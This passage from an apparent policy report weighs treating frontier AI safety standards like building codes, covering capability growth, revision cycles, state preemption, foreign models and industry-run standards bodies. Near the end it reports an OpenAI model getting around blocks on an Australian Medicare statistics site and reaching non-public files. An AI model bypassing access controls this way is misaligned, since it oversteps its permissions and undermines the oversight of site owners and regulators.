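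That rule would exclude much of the invented AI code, including the decision about the filter. A model's dangerous abilities come from its training, so a tool cannot find them by scanning for a faulty line of code. But Landwehr's approach could work well for the conventional software that protects a model from theft, and a state could start there.

In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI suggested that frontier developers agree on shared safety standards, and compared these to building codes and fire standards, which it said had "saved countless lives". It discussed public oversight separately. An agreement among developers would supply the model code, but states would still have to adopt it into law.

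California considered something closer to adoption in SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to develop and apply AI safety standards (BillTrack50's *CA SB813*). A later version gave the job to a state commission, which would have reviewed existing standards and set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" (the California Assembly's *SB 813*). Like the hypothetical act, this version would have had a public body examine outside texts and decide what level of safety to require.

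The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that it requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but does not settle the case. California will therefore have approved auditors before it has a code for them to apply. That order makes sense if the shortage of expertise is the main obstacle, as the filter case suggests.

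Under ARI's blueprint, companies, government scientists and independent researchers would contribute to minimum standards, but only a federal regulator could set them. Each revision would have to protect the public at least as well as the last. A legislature adopting a private code could apply a similar rule by forbidding deletions that increase risk. Section 2 of the hypothetical act would probably satisfy this rule, since the state would still receive every incident report.

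Other proposals rely more on private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private organisations to certify developers that volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) favours having governments set the goals and private regulators compete to find the best methods. Competition might produce better tests than a single committee would, but regulators might also compete to be lenient.

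*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) defends voluntary standards written through an open process as the best option in an imperfect world. In The Monopoly Problem's *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp also prefers a standards body to legislation, which he considers too political and too slow for setting the standards. He lists the NFPA as one example, but faults it for not policing its decisions well enough in the plastic conduit case. Members of such a body could agree not to release a product that it had found unsafe, but their agreement would not stop a company that refused to join. This is the main reason for a state to adopt the standard into law.

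Abdu and Jacobs are wary of the comparison. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, they point out that AI companies help design and market the tests that policymakers treat as neutral standards. In the filter case, a developer that had helped write the code's official test could have known in advance that the test did not include uploaded papers.

Ball raises a different worry in Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*. He argues that analogies with older technologies can limit what people imagine, partly because AI can itself be used to govern. A state that copied a building department too closely might budget for a few human inspectors and overlook that AI could make those 10,000 attempts and generate the idea of uploading the papers.

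## Can adoption by reference keep pace with AI?

If the ICC publishes a new edition of a building code every three years and a state takes two more years to adopt each one, builders can be following a five-year-old text just before the state adopts the next edition. AI models change far more in five years than steel and timber do.

### Ten doublings in a code cycle

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

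A three-year code cycle is long enough for ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024. A two-year adoption delay extends the total to five years, long enough for almost 17 doublings, or a factor of about 100,000.

How much AI time horizons grow while a text stays in force depends heavily on how quickly they double. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table shows how much they would grow at each rate.

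| Age of the text | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | about 1,000 times | 35 times |
| 5 years | about 100,000 times | 380 times |

These ages run from publication, so they leave out the time it takes to write an edition.

### Limits of the calculation

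The largest factors should not be taken literally. The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives about 13 years of full-time work, and by 100,000 more than 1,300 years, which is hard to interpret as the length of a task. METR (2026) calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because its test tasks are self-contained, whereas people usually work together on projects that long.

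The trend could also change. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But small errors compound, so a doubling time 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months would put the three-year factor at about 550 or 2,200, respectively.

AI progress may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. However, the research organisation Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and it may not extend to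 other work.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI does in practice. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of the time horizon are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A lower starting point would not change the factors in the table, because they depend only on the rate of growth. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, and slower growth would make the factors smaller.

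A more basic problem is that making a task ten times as long doesn't make it ten times as dangerous, or even consistently harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI ability has steps of equal size.

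AI's abilities also vary by subject. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. During a code cycle, AI might therefore barely improve at one dangerous task while another went from impossible to easy, and a regulator could not tell from the average trend which task had changed.

The history of METR's tests is better evidence of how fast a rule could go out of date. METR published its first results in March 2025. By January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, ranged from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, because the test set had too few hard tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements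 above 16 hours were unreliable, even though METR had already enlarged the test set once. A state that had adopted these tests for a three-year cycle would have had trouble telling the strongest models apart after 14 months.

### What dates and what lasts

Some requirements in an AI standard would go out of date much faster than others.

| Requirement | Example | How well it would last |
|---|---|---|
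| Test set | METR's software tasks | Badly, because models outgrow the hardest tasks |
| Computing threshold | California's 10^26 operations for a frontier model | Badly, because developers learn to train equally able models with less computing |
| Named safeguard | AIUC-1's control D001, which prescribes filters and citations to limit false answers | Badly, because better safeguards appear and attackers learn to beat old ones |
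| Incident reporting | California's 15-day deadline | Well, because the deadline does not depend on how a model works |
| Record keeping | ISO/IEC 42001's control 6.2.4, on documenting how a company verifies its AI systems | Well, because new methods also need records |
| Independent review | Illinois's annual audit | Well, because the auditor can examine whatever the company is currently doing |

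AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work there, write that the company revises AIUC-1 every quarter, while ISO/IEC 42001 will probably have a five-year revision cycle.

Even the durable requirements can contain parts that become outdated. California's reporting deadline should last, but its narrow definition of a reportable loss of control already fails to cover some of the ways models misbehave.

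If the law included only durable requirements, a company could satisfy all of them with a dangerous model, because such requirements are mostly about procedures. Trout and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between durability and specificity with "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards and makes certification depend on outside tests. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations, so it needs less revision but gives an auditor much less to check. A standard can avoid specifics by requiring "state-of-the-art" protection, but then somebody has to decide what that means for each model.

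A legislature would do better to put the durable duties in the main text and the perishable ones somewhere easier to change.

### How quickly building rules can change

Building rules sometimes change quickly in response to new technology. An arc-fault circuit interrupter cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a wire. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing body, investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard for it in late 1996. The National Electrical Code required the devices in 1999, according to Trout and colleagues. Federal engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although other improvements may explain part of the drop.

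Even this took about four years, not counting the time states then needed to adopt the new edition. The delay probably allowed some fires that the devices would have prevented, but the rule still fitted the problem, because wires sparked in much the same way in 1999 as in 1995. An AI test that took four years to reach a model code might be useless by then.

The 2021 IBC added three types of construction that use mass timber, a thick engineered wood that can replace steel or concrete in tall buildings. The American Wood Council's map shows that only some places have adopted them. Elsewhere, a developer who wants to build a timber tower has to seek special approval or use another material.

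A building code that is slow to change holds back new building technology, because nobody may occupy a building without a certificate. Most AI laws require no such approval before release, so if an AI code is slow to change, companies can release new models anyway and only the protections are delayed. If the law required approval before release, a slow code would delay developers too. They would then have a reason to help keep the code current, but also to press for quick, lenient updates.

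Battery storage shows another way to move faster. Utilities and insurers can also impose a storage code through tariffs, policies and contracts, as Sandia National Laboratories explains, and these requirements can go beyond local law or apply where there is none. An insurer could require AI companies to follow the latest edition of a standard each time they renewed a policy, without a hearing or a vote. But a rich developer could go without insurance, and insurers mainly care about the losses they have to pay for, which would exclude many harms to the public.

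### Requiring a result

A code lasts longer if it requires a result without prescribing how to achieve it. Trout and colleagues compare asking whether a car has brakes with asking how far it travels before it stops. An AI code could similarly limit how often attackers get past a model's safeguards and let the developer choose the safeguards. The developer in the hypothetical state's filter example could then use cleaned training data without asking for an exception, as long as the model stayed within the limit.

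A braking test stays valid for decades, but people constantly find new ways to attack AI models. A limit of one successful attack in 1,000 attempts means little if the attempts use last year's methods. A code that requires a result can therefore stay the same when safeguards change, but it can become outdated when testing changes. Requiring a result also favours companies that can afford extensive tests. A small company might prefer a list of approved safeguards to install.

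### Annexes and expiry dates

The requirements that will go out of date soonest could go in a technical annex that a state agency can revise. The legislature would vote once on the main duties, and the agency would update the tests, thresholds and named safeguards by regulation. State courts rarely object to giving an agency this kind of power, but they may reject a law that automatically adopts future editions of a private body's standard.

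An annex would reduce the delay but not eliminate it. Oklahoma's latest building rule took about eight months to go from public comments to taking effect, long enough for time horizons to grow almost fivefold at the current rate. The agency would need staff who understood the tests well enough to choose between them. Otherwise it would probably accept whatever the standards body sent, and the public decision would become a formality. The legislature would also have to decide what belongs in the annex. If the agency could change the passing score, it would be deciding how much risk the public should bear, and an elected legislature has a better claim to make that choice.

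Expiry dates would force the agency to review requirements. For example, a named safeguard could lapse after 18 months unless the agency renewed it. This would keep a code from filling up with tests that every model passes and filters that no longer stop attackers.

But expiry dates would let companies get rid of a rule they disliked by delaying its renewal, without having to win a repeal. An overworked agency could also let a good rule lapse by accident. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI when standards and national authorities were not ready, which suggests that governments under time pressure may accept less protection. It would be safer to keep the old requirement in force until the agency replaced it, and to require the agency to publish a decision by the deadline. Some obsolete rules would stay in place, but an equivalency clause could let companies use something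 better in the meantime.

### Emergency amendments

The NFPA can change a code between editions through a "tentative interim amendment". It publishes the proposal for comment, and the technical committee votes on its technical merits and on whether the matter is an emergency, according to an NFPA ballot notice from 2023. The Standards Council then decides whether to issue the amendment.

The whole process can take a few months. A proposed change to the storage rules for flammable liquids was open for comment in late January 2026, with a deadline of 5 March, according to HFM Magazine's *NFPA weekly update*. HFM Magazine later reported that the change passed the committee's ballot on 9 March. Once the council issues an amendment, it can take effect within weeks. On 15 April, the council issued an amendment on gas fire-extinguishing systems that changed the rule on studying how long people need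 to get out, and it came into force on 5 May (NFPA (2026)).

An AI standards body could use the same procedure if, say, researchers discovered that a common safeguard no longer worked. However, each state would still have to add the change to its own law, perhaps with an emergency order like the one in the hypothetical act.

Emergency changes can also become routine. The NFPA numbers the proposals for them, and the numbers rose from 1104 in August 2013 to 1873 in April 2026. That suggests about 60 a year, which is modest for an organisation with more than 300 codes, but a single AI code might need several a year. If most important changes were made this way, the ordinary procedure would matter much less, and companies might struggle to keep track of the rules in force.

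### New hidden tests every quarter

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes updating the tests much more often, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replacing any that models have outgrown. He calls for an American standards body that would examine the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would eventually write its own hidden tests. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the process had proved reliable, passing it would become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to launch the body by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

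Benchmarks would also determine which models count as frontier models, and the body would update those benchmarks regularly. That would avoid a fixed computing threshold, though a developer whose model was near the cutoff might not know whether the rules applied until it had tested the model.

At the current rate, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, so a quarterly test would be applied to models only moderately stronger than those it was designed for. None of the other remedies would keep the gap nearly that small.

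The work would be expensive. METR measures how hard a test is by paying skilled people to attempt the same tasks. Having two people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and the body might have to repeat this every quarter. AI could do some of the work, but it is still weak at designing tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models do better than those of a year ago, so this may change soon.

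Speed also makes mistakes more likely. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because some tasks are broken and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated. That would fit within Hassabis's 30 days but leave little time for a dispute. A developer that failed because of a faulty question could not easily prove it without seeing the question. The body would need to let an independent expert inspect the test in confidence.

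The benchmarks Hassabis has in mind would also tend to get harder as models improve. If a state made passing them mandatory, each update could change what the law required without any public decision. The state would be legally safer if it chose the dangers to test for and set the passing standard itself, and let the body replace only the questions.

### Speed and public review

One objection to all the faster methods is that they cut out the public review that made it acceptable to turn a private text into law. Hearings and votes at the ICC and in the states take time, but they give outsiders several chances to stop a text they dislike.

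The NFPA calls its interim amendments "tentative" because each one "has not been processed through the entire standards-making procedures" (NFPA, 2013). The committee's ballot on flammable liquids passed four days after the deadline for comments, which left members little time to consider comments that arrived late. Large AI developers could assign staff to follow every quarterly revision. A university, a small company or a consumer group probably could not, so faster updates would give the regulated companies more influence over the rules. Hidden tests limit participation further, because outsiders can't comment on questions they aren't allowed to see.

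This objection is strong when an update changes who must comply, what they must do or how much risk they may impose on others, but much weaker when it only replaces test questions that are no longer useful. Few people expect a hearing on each new version of a driving theory test, because public rules already set out what a driver has to know. If every AI model had already learned to pass the old questions, keeping them for the sake of procedure would not give the public more control over AI.

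Some review could also happen afterwards. Once the standards body had retired a set of test questions, it could publish the results and most of the questions, holding back only those that would help an attacker. Outside researchers could then look for questions that were too easy or that favoured one company's models. Some models would already have passed by then, but the agency could use the findings to correct the next set and to order a new test of any model still on the market.

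## What happens when the regulated system crosses borders?

Even a code that kept pace with AI could cause trouble if each state amended it differently. Such amendments work fairly well for building codes because a building stays in one place.

Soil, wind and snow loads vary from place to place, and a city's own engineers probably know the local conditions best. If a building collapses, it mostly hurts people in that city. The city can also keep an unsafe building empty by refusing a certificate of occupancy. Local rules add fairly little to the cost of a large building, since an architect usually has to draw new plans for each site anyway.

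A developer, by contrast, may train a model in one state, run it on servers in several others and sell access in all fifty. The model's most serious hazards hardly vary with geography, because instructions for making a pathogen are as dangerous in Vermont as in Texas. A state can forbid the company to sell to residents, but that protects them much less than keeping people out of an unsafe building does. If Ohio bars a model because it helps hackers too readily, someone in Nevada can still use it to attack a water plant in Ohio. Ohio's residents would then face much of the same risk without having the model's benefits.

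Open-weight models are harder still to control locally. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can then copy the model, run it on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot switch off those copies, so an official gains little by ordering the developer to do so. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in regulation.

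| Why local rules suit a building | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| It stays on one site | No | No |
| Its hazards depend on the place | Rarely | Rarely |
| It mostly harms people nearby | No | No |
| An official can stop people using it | Partly, by barring sales in the state | Hardly, once people have copied it |

### Two states, one standard

Suppose two states adopt the invented Frontier AI Safety Code from the worked example. One gives outside testers twenty working days with a model before its release, and the other keeps the code's ten. A developer can satisfy both by allowing twenty days. Real reporting deadlines work the same way, since a developer that meets New York's deadline also meets California's.

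Now suppose the first state requires developers to keep every conversation for a year so that investigators can trace misuse, while the second requires them to delete conversations after 30 days to protect privacy. No single policy complies with both, so the developer has to sort its users by state and run two versions of its service. This is inconvenient, but online shops already do something similar for sales tax.

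An amendment about training is much harder to confine to one state. If the first state requires developers to remove dangerous biology from the training data, a developer can train a second model for that state, sell a model trained on the filtered data everywhere, or leave the state. Suppose the second model would cost $300 million, and the state's customers would bring in $50 million of profit before the next model replaced it. The developer would not train the second model. It would leave the state if selling the filtered model everywhere would lose it more than $50 million of profit from biologists elsewhere.

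A small state would therefore risk losing access to the model, while a large one might set the rule for the whole country. Californian legislators would then be choosing a safety rule for people in Ohio, who cannot vote them out. California's amendments to its building code don't have this effect because they apply only to buildings in California.

### The case for letting states differ

CSIS describes the states as test beds for AI law. It compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine texts require or promise that developers will write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. The newer state bills leave out some stricter ideas. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down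 completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. CSIS concludes that Congress should learn from these experiments instead of treating them as an obstacle.

The comparison with building codes is good evidence of what a legislature will pass but weak evidence of what makes AI safe. Researchers could measure the effect of Florida's building code because storms hit houses built before and after it took effect. But if an AI developer follows the strictest state's rule everywhere, nobody can compare its models under two different rules.

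States can also act as a check on weak national rules, whether or not they are useful as places to experiment. Florida requires sealed roof decks, which the model code does not. States passed the frontier AI laws, while Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. If it had passed, probably no American law today would require a frontier developer to follow its own safety framework.

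One argument for uniform rules is that differences between state laws are costly for developers. So far that cost seems modest for frontier developers, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are so similar, but it would rise quickly if states began to adopt detailed tests and amend them separately. The shortage of experts is probably the better argument. Few people can tell whether a new safeguard works as well as a filter, and fifty state offices could not all hire them. A state might be able to rely on another state's experts, but then it would have little reason to write its own tests.

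### When houses crossed state lines

Building law has already dealt with a product that crosses borders. After the Second World War, American factories shipped large numbers of mobile homes across state lines. A manufacturer often could not know which town's code would apply to a house on its production line, and a local inspector could not easily check wiring the factory had sealed inside the walls. Many states adopted a private standard for these homes but enforced it unevenly.

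Congress responded in 1974 with what is now the National Manufactured Housing Construction and Safety Standards Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote a single federal code, which took effect on 15 June 1976. States and cities may not set a different standard for any aspect of a home's construction or safety that the HUD code covers. HUD-approved inspectors check the designs and the work in the factory, and the manufacturer fixes a label to each section. Building officials where the home is installed accept the label instead of opening the walls to inspect the work themselves.

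The HUD code still accounts for local hazards. It divides the country into zones for wind, snow and temperature, so a home bound for the Florida coast must resist stronger winds than one bound for Ohio. States kept control of on-site work, including foundations and anchoring.

A similar division could suit AI. National rules could cover training, security and tests for dangerous capabilities, which matter equally wherever the customers live. States could regulate local uses, such as hiring or policing.

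But a flaw in a single code can affect every state at once. HUD did not substantially strengthen its wind rules until 1994, two years after Hurricane Andrew wrecked mobile homes across South Florida. Before then, Florida could require better anchoring but not a stronger house. An AI law modelled on the 1974 Act would need either a quicker way to correct a weak federal test or a provision allowing states to exceed it.

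### Preemption and the limits on states

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state and local law. Congress can do this expressly, as it did for manufactured homes. A court can also find that a federal law implicitly preempts a state law, for example because a company cannot obey both. Some federal laws set a floor and let states be stricter, while others set a ceiling that states cannot exceed. The HUD code, which governs manufactured homes, is both, since state standards have to match it.

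The Constitution limits states even where Congress has not acted. It gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state generally may not discriminate against businesses from elsewhere or place a burden on interstate trade that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not legally drive through both states without changing its mudguards.

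A developer facing contradictory amendments would surely cite that case. But a state law is not invalid just because it changes what companies do elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. A state that required an extra safety test for models sold to its residents would probably have a good defence, because a developer can run the test without breaking any other state's law. Even the two rules on storing conversations are less clearly invalid than the mudguard requirement, since a developer can apply a different rule to each user.

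### Where federal preemption stands

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules, and the main attempts to override them had come from the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these attempts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

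In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

EPIC is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. An agency can sometimes preempt state law with a binding regulation if Congress has given it that power, but a policy statement is much weaker. Lawsuits and threats to funding can still pressure states. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's Act, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. The suits may have contributed, though Colorado had other reasons to narrow the law.

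Congress has been slower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

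Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases. If Congress passed this wording, a state that adopted the hypothetical safety code would probably have to delete its reporting and audit rules. The requirement for a certificate before release might survive because it falls outside those three areas, but developers would argue that it was really a transparency rule.

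On 19 November, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline that called for "floor preemption" instead. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. This is close to how California treats its cities' building rules. It would preserve the states as a check on Congress, but it would not prevent conflicts between the laws of two strict states. Courts would also have to decide what counts as more protective. For example, a law that makes developers publish their test results helps outside researchers but may also help attackers.

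Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. The federal-equivalence clauses in the frontier AI laws would make one easier for some states to accept.

### Models from abroad

The EU can stop its member countries from varying a harmonised standard, but no world legislature exists to do the same for other countries. A country that wants to control a foreign AI model has to act at its own border or on businesses within its territory.

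Mark Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a private regulator under federal supervision that would write rules for all frontier models used in the United States. Foreign developers would have to comply but would get no vote, much as foreign companies that list their shares on American exchanges follow rules they did not write.

Thomas would bar cloud companies, resellers and deployers from offering access to a foreign model with secret weights until the regulator had certified the American version. A determined individual could still reach the model through a foreign website. Thomas accepts this because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That is reasonable for ordinary accidents but less so for terrorism, where one such person may be the main danger.

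An open-weight developer abroad has little reason to seek approval, since it may earn nothing from American users. Thomas therefore proposes that the government test such models at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. Businesses could deploy only registered models, and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not retrained one to weaken its safeguards. If a model failed, someone who wanted to use it could pay to have it retested with added protections.

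Like the evaluations that help building officials judge a new product, the register would let one test serve many users. It would make banks and hospitals less likely to deploy an unsafe model by accident. It would do much less about a copy that a criminal runs at home, so a state or country that fears misuse has to influence developers before they publish the weights.

### Recognising each other's tests

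If every country tested every model itself, developers would face the same duplication that local codes caused for mobile homes. Thomas points to a Google white paper that describes a long-term solution, where each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. The HUD label already works similarly between states, but all the factories follow one code under one federal department. Countries would have to trust each other's tests without a common supervisor.

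Aviation shows how trust in another country's safety approvals can fail. American and European regulators rely heavily on each other's approvals of aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had approved the Boeing 737 MAX. After two of the planes crashed within five months, China and the EU grounded the model in March 2019 before the United States did. European regulators then did their own review before letting it fly again. Countries that recognise each other's AI tests would need a similar right to suspend recognition, and enough expertise of their own to know when to use it.

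A government may go easy on an AI company it sees as a national champion. Some tests for biological or cyber weapons are secret, so a foreign regulator might see only the result. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would have to accept other countries' approvals and could offer only access to their markets in return.

### Australia's plan

Australia, which depends heavily on foreign models, plans to use its market this way. On 10 November 2026, its government announced six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), companies would have to:

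- keep security controls throughout development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- follow updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government has not specified the amounts. The government had already stopped relying on voluntary standards in July, which White & Case's *Australian AI Update* calls a reversal. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* expects a bill on mandatory AI standards in early 2027, but in November the government gave no date for introducing the six duties.

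The plan followed an incident on 18 June involving an OpenAI model that was researching public spending on medicines. The model got around blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached files that were not public. The files contained aggregated data and no personal details. OpenAI reported the breach three months later in an email to a generic public inbox, according to Jacqueline So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026).

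An Australian permit to sell the model would not have prevented this breach, because a model can reach a country's websites without being on sale there. The breach may have happened during training. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff can now stop training if a model improperly accesses the internet. Australia's duties would cover development as well as deployment, so the regulator could penalise a company for poor controls in a foreign laboratory, provided the company wanted to keep doing business in Australia. Checking those controls would be harder, because Australian inspectors would need the company's consent to enter the laboratory.

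The inquiry also proposed that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Training needs a large data centre, which stands on one site and needs local permits, so the condition would restore some of the power that a building department has. But it works only if companies want to train in Australia. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argues that the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the supply chain for frontier AI, and she wants the country to attract more training.

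If many countries followed Australia's example but set different standards, developers would face the two-state problem on a larger scale. The plan's requirement for independent evaluations leaves room to avoid this, because Australia could accept one that another country's institute had already carried out.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, could make such acceptance easier. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, so that people can compare them, and to create a public repository (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

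Comparable test results would help one country decide whether to accept another's approval, but would not oblige it to do so. If British and Japanese testers reported the same measurements for the same model, Australia would have better grounds for relying on either country's results.

Canada's first list of signatories to the AI safety declaration had six countries, and the call remained open to others, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The Dutch government's list has nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. A common framework without the two leading AI countries would leave out the governments best placed to inspect most frontier developers.

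The French safety group CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The call sets no deadlines or penalties. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so a company's duties still depend on what each country adopts. Under that wording, a country could adopt a shared international standard by reference, amend it, or adopt nothing.

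The signatories recognised that legal frameworks should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border harm, but they did not agree on whose courts would hear a claim. Developers promised to build in ways to shut down models "within their control", which excludes any open-weight copy that someone else has downloaded. They acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards but did not commit to any particular measure against it.

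## Who would write the AI code, and who would check compliance?

In late 2026, the main plan for a new American body to write AI standards came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies its standards would cover.

Companies influence building codes too, but public officials cast the deciding votes on the International Building Code. None of the main plans for AI would give officials that power within the standards body. At most, a federal agency would approve or reject the finished text.

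### From Hassabis's essay to a company-run body

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios that the crackdown was "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

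In his essay of 14 July, Hassabis modelled his proposed testing body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would pay for the new body, but most of its board members would be independent. Hassabis wants winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, to sit alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew.

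The idea quickly found supporters, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser who has generally opposed anything resembling a licensing regime (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would have supervised the new regulator.

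That plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The government's own experts were also short of leadership. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, lost its director in July after about three months. (The centre's name may have changed since President Trump's September order on the term "artificial intelligence".)

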